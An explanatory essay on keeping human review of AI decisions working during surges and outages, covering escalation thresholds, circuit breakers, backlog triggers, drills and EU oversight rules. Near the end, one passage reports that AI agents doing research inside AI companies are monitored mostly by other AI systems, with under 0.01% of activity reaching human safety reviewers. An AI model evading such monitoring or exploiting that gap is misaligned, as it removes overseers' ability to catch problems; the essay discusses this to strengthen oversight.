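An organisation can avoid estimating the cost of delay by deciding how many cases each person should receive. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to fraud alerts with a system called DeCCaF. The system estimates how likely the model and each analyst are to decide a given alert correctly. It then searches for the assignment that minimises the total cost of errors while keeping everyone within their limit. Managers can change the limits from day to day without retraining the system, for example when somebody is off sick.

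In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. It can also learn from ordinary records in which only one analyst decided each alert. Many earlier methods need every analyst's decision on every training case, which few organisations have.

If 200 doubtful cases arrived in an hour and the twelve reviewers could handle only 60 between them, DeCCaF would give them the 60 where their judgement would help most. The model would decide the other 140, so no backlog would form. This is sensible for card payments, which can't wait. For insurance claims it could waste capacity, because once the surge ends the reviewers have time for ten more claims an hour, which they could have spent on claims the model has already decided. A rule that accounts for the harm caused by delay can keep some of those claims waiting for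 review if that harm is small.

Alves and colleagues also warn against the common practice of training the model and the escalation rule together without counting the model's mistakes on cases meant for people. The model then specialises in the cases it will decide and may be particularly bad at the others, some of which it has to decide whenever the threshold rises or reviewers are away. DeCCaF avoids this by training the model on every case.

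### Does a rising threshold hide a safety failure?

Raising the threshold during a surge keeps waiting times short but hides errors, because the model decides doubtful cases that people would normally check. If the model decides 120 such cases an hour and gets 40% of them wrong, customers receive 48 wrong decisions an hour that never appear in the backlog. In Wang and Rachev's table, the policy with the shortest queue was the worst, with 16 times as many severe errors as the best one.

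This is a serious objection to a threshold that can rise without limit, but the upper limit that Wang and Rachev use to define the capacity boundary answers it well. If the invented service caps the threshold at 0.5, and the threshold rises by 0.1 for every 100 waiting cases, as in the simple estimate, it reaches the cap when the backlog is 200. The queue then shrinks if only 40 cases an hour score above 0.5, but keeps growing by 20 an hour if 80 do. Managers can see from this growth that the team is too small for the cases people must review, and that they need more reviewers or less intake.

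The limit works only if the scores still reflect the risk. After the faulty update described earlier, a score of 0.5 would mean an 83% chance of error, so under the same limit the model would decide cases it was never meant to decide. The organisation should set the limit as an actual error rate and use recent audits to convert it into a score. Without recent audits, it can't know whether the limit still works. Wang and Rachev's simulation doesn't show how well such a limit works in practice, because the policies it compared were chosen to minimise cost and didn't include one.

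A service can also record every case it releases that it would have escalated at the ordinary threshold. Counting these cases alongside the backlog shows the extra risk during the surge. If the decisions can be reversed, reviewers can return to the riskiest ones when they have time. But a released payment or a deleted file may be impossible to recover, so those cases need a lower escalation threshold from the start.

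## When to slow or stop the system

If the escalation threshold has reached its upper limit and the queue is still growing, the service has to change how it handles cases overall. Software engineers have long faced the same problem with overloaded servers, and many of their methods also work for review queues. But a person whose claim is refused may go without the money, whereas a program can usually retry a failed request a moment later.

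| Action | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the queue | Longer waits for low-priority cases | People whose cases seem least urgent |
| Limit intake | Cases turned away | New applicants |
| Use a simpler rule or another model | More wrong decisions | Applicants if it refuses too much, the organisation or the public if it approves too much |
| Hold decisions | Delay | Everyone with a pending case, including the easy ones |
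| Stop the model | Loss of all automatic decisions | Depends on what happens to the cases that keep arriving |

### Reordering the queue

Reordering the queue is the least disruptive option because it turns nobody away. According to *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, an article by an Amazon Web Services engineer, customers with a backlog prefer their newest data processed first. Some Amazon systems therefore move old items to a separate queue and return to them after catching up.

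If reviewers work in order of arrival, the three-hour surge makes about 1,160 cases miss the four-hour deadline. If the service instead sets aside any case that arrives while 240 are already waiting, reviewers start all the others on time and only about 180 are late. Recovery still takes 42 hours, and the people in those 180 cases each wait between 25 and 42 hours.

Choosing cases for human review by how much harm a delay would do is fairer than choosing them by when they arrived. In an outage, reviewers have no risk scores, but they can still see the amount of a claim and whether the decision can be reversed.

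In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, Yanacek recommends finishing work already under way before starting more. A claim that needs only a second signature should therefore be reviewed before a new one. He also advises dropping requests whose senders have stopped waiting. A review team can drop a withdrawn claim, but a late claim still needs a decision.

### Limiting intake

AWS describes a simple limit on intake that tightens as the backlog grows. The company needed something similar in October 2025, when a database failure left the system that manages its physical servers with a huge backlog. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), tasks timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, so the system made no progress even after the database recovered. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and almost two hours passed before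 they limited incoming work and began restarting machines. The system recovered just over an hour later. Repeat submissions can likewise keep a review team from reducing its backlog.

Limiting all intake also turns away cases that don't need a person. If the model is escalating 20% of cases and the team can review 60 an hour, the service has to cut intake from 1,000 cases an hour to 300. The model would have decided 560 of the 700 cases turned away each hour alone. Limiting only the types of case that the model escalates most would turn away far fewer cases that don't need review.

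Amazon's retail business generally keeps accepting orders when a backlog builds, and handles the most urgent first. This approach makes sense when losing a case is worse than deciding it late.

### Switching to a simpler rule or another model

Without a model, an insurer could apply simple rules, such as paying every claim under £200 from a customer with no history of fraud. But in a full outage, these rules would have to settle 94% of cases for the twelve reviewers to keep up. If the rules settled 90%, the queue would grow by 40 cases an hour.

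Switching methods can also spread the failure. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage of Amazon's shopping website in about 2001. The web servers read delivery times from caches, which held copies of recent data, and queried a central database if a cache failed. When all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database and locked it up. The original fault affected only delivery times, but the fallback to the database took down the whole website and halted Amazon's warehouses worldwide.

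Amazon now avoids fallbacks where it can and uses the essential ones as often as possible in normal operation. A review service could do the same by letting its simpler rule decide 1% of suitable cases every day. This would show whether the rule still works, but not whether the systems it depends on can handle all the traffic at once.

### Holding decisions and stopping the model

Holding cases until the model recovers is often the best response to an outage, if the cases can wait. The service accepts them but keeps them out of the review queue, then runs them through the model when it is working again. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on software design, describes a similar case in which a credit card authorisation waits in a queue until the system can process it.

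A hold can also limit the damage when a model makes errors with high confidence. The audit takes about 26 hours to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 6%, so delaying every automatic decision by that long would let the organisation withdraw most of the extra errors before they take effect. The delay would also keep nearly 25,000 decisions waiting at any time, so a permanent hold makes sense only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments.

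Reviewers can rarely take over the new cases after a stop. Even if the service stopped the model for only a tenth of its traffic, each hour the queue would receive about 145 cases and grow by 85. A stop therefore usually also requires a hold, a simpler rule or a limit on intake.

### Refusing or approving by default

Some cases can't wait, and the service has to refuse or approve them without a review. Let p be the share of these cases that ought to be refused, A the cost of a wrong approval and R the cost of a wrong refusal. Refusing by default does less harm when

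$$p>\frac{R}{A+R}$$

Suppose an AI agent asks for permission to delete files. If a harmful deletion costs £10,000 and a needless refusal costs £5, refusing is better when more than about one request in 2,000 is harmful. Now suppose that wrongly paying an insurance claim costs the insurer £500 and wrongly refusing one costs the claimant £300. Approving claims is then better overall unless more than 37.5% of them are invalid, but an insurer that counts only its own losses will always prefer to refuse.

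The value of p should come from the cases that need a default, because doubtful cases are more likely to be invalid than ordinary ones. The harm a refusal does also depends on how easily someone can undo it. If a reviewer will reopen the case the next day without the applicant having to ask, the refusal is little worse than a delay.

A service can also end up with a default that nobody intended, so it should decide in advance what to do with a case that has no score. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, suffered an outage after a file used to identify bots doubled in size (Cloudflare, 2025). ilert, which sells incident-response software, explains that Cloudflare's newer servers returned errors, while the older ones gave visitors a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked visitors with low scores therefore turned away real people.

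Even a well-chosen default may not protect against degraded output. AWS designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking component if it failed. In the October outage, the component returned invalid answers instead of failing, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube kept reviewers at home during the pandemic in 2020. Its software still worked, but far fewer people could check the results, so the company had to choose a default for millions of videos. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. The company could remove only what its remaining reviewers could handle and leave some harmful videos up, or it could let software remove more videos and make more mistakes. It chose the second, and accepted a particularly high error rate for child safety and violent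 extremism.

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* give most of the figures:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
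| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | 161,000 |

YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled, but these totals rose by 87%. Some of the increase may also have come from people uploading more videos while stuck at home. International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* reports that YouTube gave this as a reason but would not disclose how much uploads had grown.

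The number of wrong removals is also uncertain. YouTube reinstated only 1.4% of the videos it removed, but uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If half of all removals had been wrong, as half of the appealed ones were, the total would be 5.7 million. That is probably much too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But YouTube wrote that its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by software in a normal quarter, so the true number was probably well above the 161,000 it reinstated.

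Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the removed videos, which doesn't mean that it removed them without review. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* (2022) shows that software still first detected 93% two years later, when removals had fallen to 4.4 million a quarter.

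YouTube reduced the harm of its mistakes. It stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can cost someone their channel, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra resources to appeals. Checking 325,000 appeals takes far less work than checking 11.4 million removals, but it helps only people who appeal.

Facebook also sent many moderators home, but International Business Times reports that it ended up enforcing its rules less.

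### Deriving a backlog trigger

The longest backlog that still lets reviewers start a new case on time is their capacity multiplied by the deadline, which gives the invented service its limit of 240 cases. The service has to act before then, because the backlog keeps growing until the action takes effect. If K is capacity, H the deadline in hours, g the hourly growth of the backlog and a the hours an action takes to work, the trigger is

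$$T=KH-ga$$

In the surge, the backlog grows by 140 cases an hour. If the action takes an hour, the service must act when the backlog reaches 240 − 140 = 100 cases, about 43 minutes into the surge. An hour is realistic if somebody has to be called. AWS allows about 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a software backlog, find the cause and reduce the load.

| Failure | Growth an hour | Time to reach 240 | Trigger if action takes an hour | Trigger if action takes 10 minutes |
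|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% escalated | 40 | 6 hours | 200 | 233 |
| 20% escalated | 140 | 1 hour 43 minutes | 100 | 216 |
| Full outage | 940 | 15 minutes | None | 83 |

In a full outage, the backlog passes the limit in about 15 minutes, so a trigger based on the backlog can't leave enough time for an action that takes an hour. The system must instead stop intake automatically in response to failed requests.

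Engineers use a circuit breaker, software that stops sending requests to a failing system. The breaker in *Circuit Breaker* trips after five failures in a row. At 1,000 cases an hour, a full outage would trip it in 18 seconds, before the backlog could build up.

That rule works poorly in a partial outage, though. If a quarter of requests fail at random, five failures in a row take about 80 minutes on average, by which time the backlog has passed 300. The article's alternative, a 50% failure rate, would probably never trip in such an outage, although twelve reviewers can't keep up once just over 1% of requests fail. A better rule would be to trip after five failures within five minutes, consecutive or not. It would trip in little more than a minute, and almost never by chance if only one or two requests normally fail each hour. The service could then hold the failed cases and keep accepting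 the rest.

In the surge, the service must act by the time the backlog reaches 100, and acting earlier is usually better. Under the Erlang model used for ordinary hours, the backlog would be 40 or more for less than three hours a year, so a trigger at 40 would cause few false alarms. It would go off 17 minutes into the surge. But if ordinary arrivals were 59 an hour instead of 50, the backlog would eventually be at or above 100 about 17% of the time, and the team would need more reviewers before a backlog trigger could be useful.

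The calculation should use reviewers' capacity during the failure. If losing the model's summaries doubles review times, capacity falls to 30 an hour and the backlog limit falls to 120. In the same surge, the backlog would grow by 170 an hour and pass the limit before an action that takes an hour could take effect.

AWS prefers to monitor how long items have been waiting. This helps find stuck cases, but it is a slow way to detect a surge. After 43 minutes, the oldest case in the queue has waited only half an hour, while the newest will wait an hour and 40 minutes.

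### Burn-rate alerts

Engineers often set alarms by how quickly failures use up an allowance. In Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a service that promises 99.9% success over 30 days has an error budget of 0.1% of its requests. The burn rate is the actual failure rate divided by the allowed one. Google suggests alerting an engineer immediately if failures use more than 2% of the month's budget in an hour (a burn rate of 14.4) or 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6). If they use 10% in three days, an engineer can deal with it the next working day.

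This catches both sudden and slow failures, but a monthly budget can allow far more failures than a review queue can handle. Suppose the invented service promises 99% success and 5% of requests begin to fail. The burn rate is 5, which is too low for an immediate alert, and the less urgent alert comes after about 14 hours. Meanwhile, the queue receives 97 or 98 cases an hour and passes the 240-case limit, which is the reviewers' actual budget, in less than six and a half hours.

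Google also warns against waiting for a problem to last a fixed time before raising an alarm. A one-hour wait delays the response to a total outage as much as to a mild one. A rule that requires ten minutes of continuous errors would never trigger an alarm for a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten.

### Ending an action

If the service starts and ends an action at the same backlog, it will keep switching the action on and off. Suppose it closes the queue to new escalations when the backlog reaches 100 and reopens it as soon as the backlog falls below 100. Reviewers finish a case within a minute, the queue reopens, and less than half a minute later it closes again. If the queue reopens only when the backlog falls to 40, it stays closed for an hour and then open for about 26 minutes, even if the surge continues.

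A similar problem worsened the October 2025 outage at AWS. New servers had joined before their network connections were ready, so automatic health checks kept switching between pass and fail, and AWS's systems repeatedly removed servers and restored them. The extra work overloaded the health checks, which led to an automatic response that took working servers out of service. Engineers had to turn that response off. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity it can remove at once, and a review service could similarly limit how many cases an automatic action may refuse before a person confirms it.

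Requiring a minimum period of normal operation before ending a hold also helps, because a first recovery may not last. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, service came back and then failed again. Waiting an hour would delay another 1,000 cases, which is acceptable if those cases can wait.

A circuit breaker tests for recovery by letting a few requests through. In the example in *Circuit Breaker*, one success is enough to restore normal service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* requires several successes in a row, and a single failure stops traffic again. For an AI model, a success has to mean a correct answer, so the service should first test the model on past cases with known answers.

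Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* suggests restarting crashing servers by fixing the original cause, letting through perhaps 1% of traffic, and then increasing it gradually. In the invented service, 1% is ten cases an hour, too few to learn much from. At 10%, the model handles 100 cases an hour and normally escalates about five. If it escalates 20, the fault behind the surge is probably still there.

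The service should also release held cases gradually. After an eight-hour outage it would have 8,000 held cases, and rerunning them all at once would escalate about 400 to a team that can start only 240 within the deadline. It could instead rerun 4,000 immediately and then 200 an hour, which would send reviewers about ten extra cases an hour and use up their spare capacity. AWS had a similar problem in October. When its server management system recovered at 5:28 a.m., the delayed work moved to the network system, which didn't return to normal until 10:36.

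### Who may order or override a stop

*Circuit Breaker* recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand, and that the software log every change. In a review service, the senior reviewer on each shift should be able to stop automatic decisions without asking anyone. At the earlier costs of £50 for a wrong decision and 50p for each hour a case waits, a mistaken one-hour hold costs about £250. If the model's error rate has risen from 2% to 6%, the same hold prevents about £1,900 of harm. A hold is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 13%. The case for stopping on suspicion is weaker where delay is dangerous.

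Restarting needs more evidence than stopping, because a wrong restart brings the errors back. The person who decides should have seen the test results and should not have a target for the number of cases decided. That person also needs a way to override an automatic stop, as AWS's engineers did when the health checks were wrong. Google advises including a quick way to turn off complicated emergency measures, since they can start when they aren't wanted.

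Temporary changes can easily outlast the emergency. After the Cloudflare outage, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including who had approved emergency changes and whether there was a plan to undo them. Giving every override a named owner and an expiry time would address both questions.

Managers also need to see how many cases the service is holding or refusing. Yanacek warns that rejecting excess requests can keep a server's load too low to trigger added capacity. A review service could have the same problem if holding cases keeps the backlog below 240, so that nobody calls in extra reviewers. Average waiting times can also mislead, because a service that instantly refuses 60% of its cases will have a median decision time close to zero.

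## Testing reviewers and triggers before a failure

The plans for the invented service assume that each reviewer finishes five cases an hour, that somebody answers the alarm, and that a hold on new cases takes effect within an hour. An organisation can test these assumptions before a real failure, but few seem to do so regularly. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports on a vendor's poll in which companies considered themselves ready for failures of AI agents but seldom tested their recovery.

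Testing on past cases takes the fewest resources and puts nobody at risk. Tests on live work are the most realistic, but they need safeguards for the people waiting for a decision.

### Timing reviews with and without the model

An organisation can start by timing reviewers on past cases, showing them the model's output on a random half. The times for the other half can be used to estimate how many cases the team could review during an outage. To estimate capacity after the loss of one component, such as the summaries, the organisation can hide only that component.

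Estimating the average review time takes more reviews than managers might expect. If review times vary as much as the Erlang formulas assume, an average of 12 minutes over 100 reviews is uncertain by about 2.4 minutes either way. A real increase of 2.4 minutes would use up all of the team's spare capacity, so 100 reviews can't reliably show whether any is left. Giving each case to two people, one with the model's output and one without, makes the comparison more precise because a hard case then raises both averages.

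Managers can learn little from timing reviewers about how they work with hundreds of cases waiting. Reviewers may also hurry, or take unusual care, when they know someone is timing them. Managers should check the answers as well as the times, and keep both out of performance reviews.

### Replaying past traffic through a simulated queue

A replay feeds a past week's cases into a simulated queue at their original arrival times. Engineers then add a fault, for example by raising every risk score, and see when each alarm would have gone off. Replaying normal weeks shows how many false alarms to expect.

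A replay can also show how much work a backup model would send to reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. If switching to the backup raised the invented service's escalations in the same proportion, they would rise from 50 to about 66 an hour, more than the team can finish.

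Engineers set the pace of the simulated reviewers, so they should also run the replay at slower paces. The replay can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to include, and past traffic may differ from the traffic in a crisis. ITWeb's *Why failover testing matters* (2026) describes a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 that lasted just over 30 hours. Maintenance sent traffic down a different path and exposed a hidden bug, which Microsoft's load tests had missed because the traffic mix in its labs differed from the live mix.

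Decisions made in the simulated queue won't affect customers as long as the queue has no connection to the systems that send letters and payments. Engineers should also remove personal details from the copied cases or restrict who can see them.

### Talking through a failure

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imagined failure and decide what they would do. It takes about an hour and affects no customers. TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live* proposes a 40-minute version for broadcast engineers, built around an AI-generated incident summary that confidently identifies the wrong equipment as the cause. A review team could run a similar exercise with a summary that attributes a jump in escalations to a news event. In this scenario, reviewers are overriding only 10% of the model's answers, which points to a scoring fault.

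The scenario should also remove resources the plan relies on. In early September 2026, outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI overlapped for two to three hours, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, so a backup from another provider might have been down too. An outage can also hit the office that was meant to lend reviewers. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* cites 39 IT outages that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals over 20 years, and 44% of those outages hit several sites at once.

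A failure may also make the phone list unavailable. After a cyberattack on a general hospital, staff could no longer open the contact lists stored on its computers. The checklist in *When all computers shut down* therefore includes another way to reach people, along with blank paper forms in every department.

A tabletop exercise can't show whether people can do what they say they would do. Google found many such gaps when it began deliberately breaking its own systems in companywide drills. *Weathering the Unexpected* reports that in the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40 callers.

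In the same programme of drills, a simulated earthquake cut off Google's headquarters. An approvals system moved to its backup, but everyone who could approve requests or change the list of approvers was at headquarters. Engineers elsewhere were supposed to take over the alerts, but the drill had also disabled the system needed to redirect those alerts. A review team could easily have the same problem if only one manager can authorise overtime or stop the model.

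These drills caused some accidental outages and lost revenue, even though one of the rules in *Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), a set of workshop notes on the programme, was that they should not affect outside users. Google's precautions included a plan for reversing each test and a central team that monitored all of them. If Google already knew a service would break, it left that service out of the test and recorded it as having failed.

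### Inserting cases with known answers

An organisation can measure how many errors reviewers catch by putting cases with known answers into the queue, including some where the model's suggestion is wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that it may also keep reviewers engaged and maintain their skills. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends regularly measuring how many inserted faults people catch unaided. It also proposes comparing the override rate with the model's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing its output.

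That comparison depends on where the cases come from. About 35% of the suggestions in the invented service's queue are wrong, so a careful reviewer would almost never go ten cases without overriding one. In the audit sample, where 2% of answers are wrong, the same reviewer has a 36% chance of finding no errors in 50 cases. If the organisation inserts errors itself, it knows how many there are to find and can tell whether the reviewer missed any of them.

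A test built from the model's known mistakes will contain too many easy ones, because reviewers caught most of them. Adding errors found through appeals, complaints or a second reading helps correct this. A test based on past errors still cannot show how reviewers will handle a new kind of mistake.

The main risk to customers is that a test decision takes effect. Each inserted case needs a hidden mark that stops the service from paying or refusing anything. Inserting copies of old cases is safer than putting wrong suggestions on live ones. If a test alters a live suggestion, a second person should check that case before the decision goes out. Like audits, inserted cases take reviewers' time from real ones, so a test that inserts five an hour needs an extra reviewer while it runs.

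### How many known errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong suggestions in ordinary hours and managers want to know whether this falls to 80% in a surge. With detection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of wrong suggestions needed in each condition is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.09+0.16)}{0.1^2}=196$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to one test in 20 when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The test therefore needs about 200 wrong suggestions in ordinary hours and another 200 in a surge. Cases with correct suggestions don't count towards either total.

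With only 20 wrong suggestions in each condition, the measured difference in catch rate would be uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, so even a fall from 90% to 70% could be chance. The number needed also depends on the usual catch rate. If reviewers normally catch only half of the wrong suggestions, telling 50% from 40% takes about 390 in each condition.

The formula treats every case as independent, but some reviewers catch more than others. Using the same reviewers in both conditions removes most of that difference from the comparison.

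### Switching the model off for some of the work

The most realistic test is to send a small random share of live cases to reviewers who can't see the model's output. This measures how long reviews take and shows whether the manual fallback works with current files, logins and staff.

Even 1% of traffic would use nearly all of the twelve reviewers' spare capacity. Two more reviewers would bring utilisation back to about 85%. The test also can't reproduce a full outage, when the other 99% of cases need a decision at the same time.

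A medical trial offers one way to protect the people whose cases are in the test. The trial protocol *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* compares fracture diagnosis in emergency departments with AI switched on and off. Clinicians without AI follow their usual practice, and a radiologist or specialist radiographer later reads the X-rays in both groups. A review service could similarly run the model on the test cases in the background, hide its answers from the reviewers, and send any case where they disagree to a second person before the decision takes effect. The service should leave urgent cases out of the test and end it if waits pass a set limit.

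Running people and AI in parallel can also make an unplanned outage harmless. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, an overload stopped the AI for 14 days, during which 3,610 examinations took place. Radiologists' reports were still available because the AI ran alongside normal care. This protection depends on people doing all of the work, which isn't feasible for a service with 1,000 cases an hour.

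### A full test plan for a 20% surge

The plan uses a copy of the invented service, loaded with past cases whose correct answers are known. Decisions made in the test don't reach customers. Twelve off-duty reviewers are paid to take part while the usual shift handles the live queue.

The reviewers attend six eight-hour sessions. Four, chosen at random, contain a surge, and only the test controller knows which. In those sessions, the controller picks a moment in the first hour and raises the escalated share from 5% to 20% for three hours.

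On its own, a scoring fault like this would cut the share of wrong suggestions in the queue from 35% to about 10%. The controller replaces enough right suggestions with wrong ones to keep the share at 35%. If the share fell, a change in detection could be due to errors being rarer rather than to the surge.

An alarm goes off when the backlog reaches 40. The senior reviewer then tells the service to admit only as many cases as reviewers finish and to hold the rest. After three hours, the controller restores the scores and the service reruns all waiting and held cases through the model. About 105 of the 420 should still need a person.

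| Measure | Expected | Pass level |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity while there is a backlog | 60 cases an hour | At least 55 |
| Time from fault to alarm | 17 minutes | At most 30 minutes |
| Time from alarm to action | Up to an hour | At most an hour |
| Longest wait, including time on hold | 2.5 hours | At most 4 hours |
| Wrong suggestions missed | 10% | At most 15% over the four surges |
| Right suggestions overturned | 5% | At most 10% |
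| Recovery time after the fault ends | 10.5 hours | At most 24 hours |

Managers should fix the pass levels before the first session, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the team achieves. The levels also have to be consistent with each other. A team that barely passes the first three has about 218 cases waiting when the hold starts, just under four hours' work, and would then recover in about 22 hours. The limit on overturning correct answers stops reviewers from passing by overriding everything.

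Each session ends before the queue has recovered, so a simulation uses the reviewers' pace during the session to calculate how much longer recovery would take. Because that pace varies by chance, a team that can average 60 cases an hour would average fewer than 55 in about one session in 25.

Reviewers see about 63 wrong suggestions in each three-hour surge. One surge is enough to test the alarm and the hold, but a team whose true miss rate is 20% would still meet the 15% level about one time in six. Over four surges, with about 252 wrong suggestions, that team would pass only about 2% of the time, while a team that misses 10% would almost always pass. The two ordinary sessions supply about 280 more wrong suggestions for comparison. Managers should look at the first surge separately, because by the fourth the reviewers have had more practice than they would before a real failure.

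At £15 a review, each session costs about £7,200 and all six cost about £43,200. A smaller organisation could run one surge session to test the queue and alarms, then measure error detection more cheaply by inserting known cases during ordinary hours over several weeks.

Some pass conditions should allow no failures. *Entity-aware pathology workflow informatics* sets out pass conditions for a proposed, still unbuilt laboratory system. In one scenario, the system passes only if every sample and image remains traceable and the software takes no diagnostic action itself. In the review plan, the session should fail if even one test decision reaches a customer, however well the reviewers did.

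The plan doesn't test the audit alarm for confident errors. Engineers can test it separately by feeding the CUSUM chart invented audit results with a 6% error rate and checking who responds.

### Why an announced drill flatters the result

People prepare for a drill they know about. They read the procedure, make sure the right manager is available and watch for the alarm. If the senior reviewer is waiting at a desk and starts the hold 10 minutes after the alarm, the backlog peaks at about 63, compared with 180 if reaching the same person takes an hour in a real surge. Reviewers who have just heard that some suggestions will be wrong are also likely to check them more carefully than usual.

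Organisers also tend to choose a quiet time. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that announced a 90-minute shutdown of its records system, starting at 2 a.m. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, but staff issued only 22 prescriptions through the emergency system, and each took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. With 282 people using that system, a queue could hardly form. Doing the work at night was right for patients, but the result is weak evidence of how the emergency system would perform on a weekday morning.

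In an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019) report an unplanned eight-hour failure at a London intensive care unit. Staff switched to paper as planned, but patchy loss of the network delayed diagnosis of the fault. A scheduled shutdown doesn't test this diagnosis because everyone already knows what has failed.

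Pilots also do worse when an emergency surprises them. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues in which 18 pilots faced a stall, a sudden change in wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. They responded more slowly and followed procedures less correctly when the event was unexpected. An older study in the same review found slow and inappropriate responses when automation malfunctioned.

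Realistic training may help. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a study by Gillen in which crews trained to manage startle did equally well in two emergencies, though he wanted research on how long the benefit lasts. *Negative transfer of training*, a simulator study of stall recovery, describes a possible hazard when pilots practise at their own pace and then face a surprising event, but most of the differences between its training groups were not statistically significant.

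This evidence applies only loosely to a review queue, because a pilot may have seconds to recover from a stall, while a reviewer who notices something odd has minutes to think. The delay in recognising the problem and finding the procedure probably applies to reviewers more than the effects of startle do.

Everywan, a technology vendor, makes a reasonable case for announcing drills anyway. It argues that a surprise drill measures how much people panic and uses up the trust needed for the next one. It also recommends having someone who didn't write the procedure run it, because the writer fills any gaps from memory.

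A good compromise is to tell staff the month and the rules but not the day. Google's rules included labelling messages about the drill clearly and giving real emergencies priority. Hospitals have also given real emergencies priority. *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* reports on 36 simulated emergencies on working wards. Staff interrupted six of the simulations for real emergencies or acutely ill patients. The simulations still revealed 30 faults in equipment and procedures, half of which delayed treatment. On one ward, for example, a defibrillator had no electrodes attached. The hospital could have prevented all but one of the faults.

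### Published tests of AI fallback

On 26 March 2026, Synthetic Users, a company that sells interviews with AI-generated personas, practised moving from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's. *Business Continuity & Technology Resiliency Exercise 2026* (Ventura, 2026) reports that the switch took 38 minutes against a target of two hours, and that the output was acceptable compared with a baseline, but it gives no figures for quality. Ventura ran the exercise and is also responsible for the company's technology and security.

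The company passed every target, but some targets were generous. Moving the application to other servers took 3 hours and 12 minutes. The step-by-step plan allowed 90 minutes, but the move passed because the formal limit was four hours. A review service would need to check such limits against its queue before adopting them. If every case went to a person until the switch was complete, the invented service would build up about 595 cases in 38 minutes and 1,880 in two hours.

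*ContinuityBench* (2026) tests whether a second provider can continue a conversation after the first one fails. The test system forwards the earlier messages, and the researchers check whether the fallback model remembers facts from them. All ten responses in one manual check passed, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The test also measures only memory, so a fallback model could pass it and still escalate twice as many cases as the first model.

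Neither test involved human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds the same gap in the review of AI agents that do research inside AI companies. Other AI systems monitor most of that activity, and less than 0.01% of it reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. The paper proposes measuring how reliably these reviewers catch problems that the monitors miss, and reports that nobody has run or published a comparable test.

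### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, Article 14 requires the people overseeing a system to be able to monitor it and to detect and deal with anomalies. Article 26 covers organisations that use such systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered through EU product law. A system already in service by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An organisation that replaces its model after the deadline should therefore check whether the replacement counts as a significant change.

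More detailed guidance is still to come. The regulation provides for European Commission guidelines on applying several articles, including 14 and 26. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the European AI standards continues.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations, in its AI Risk Management Framework, to define and document how people oversee their AI. Financial firms should also check the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the UK's rules on impact tolerances, which concern firms' ability to withstand disruption.

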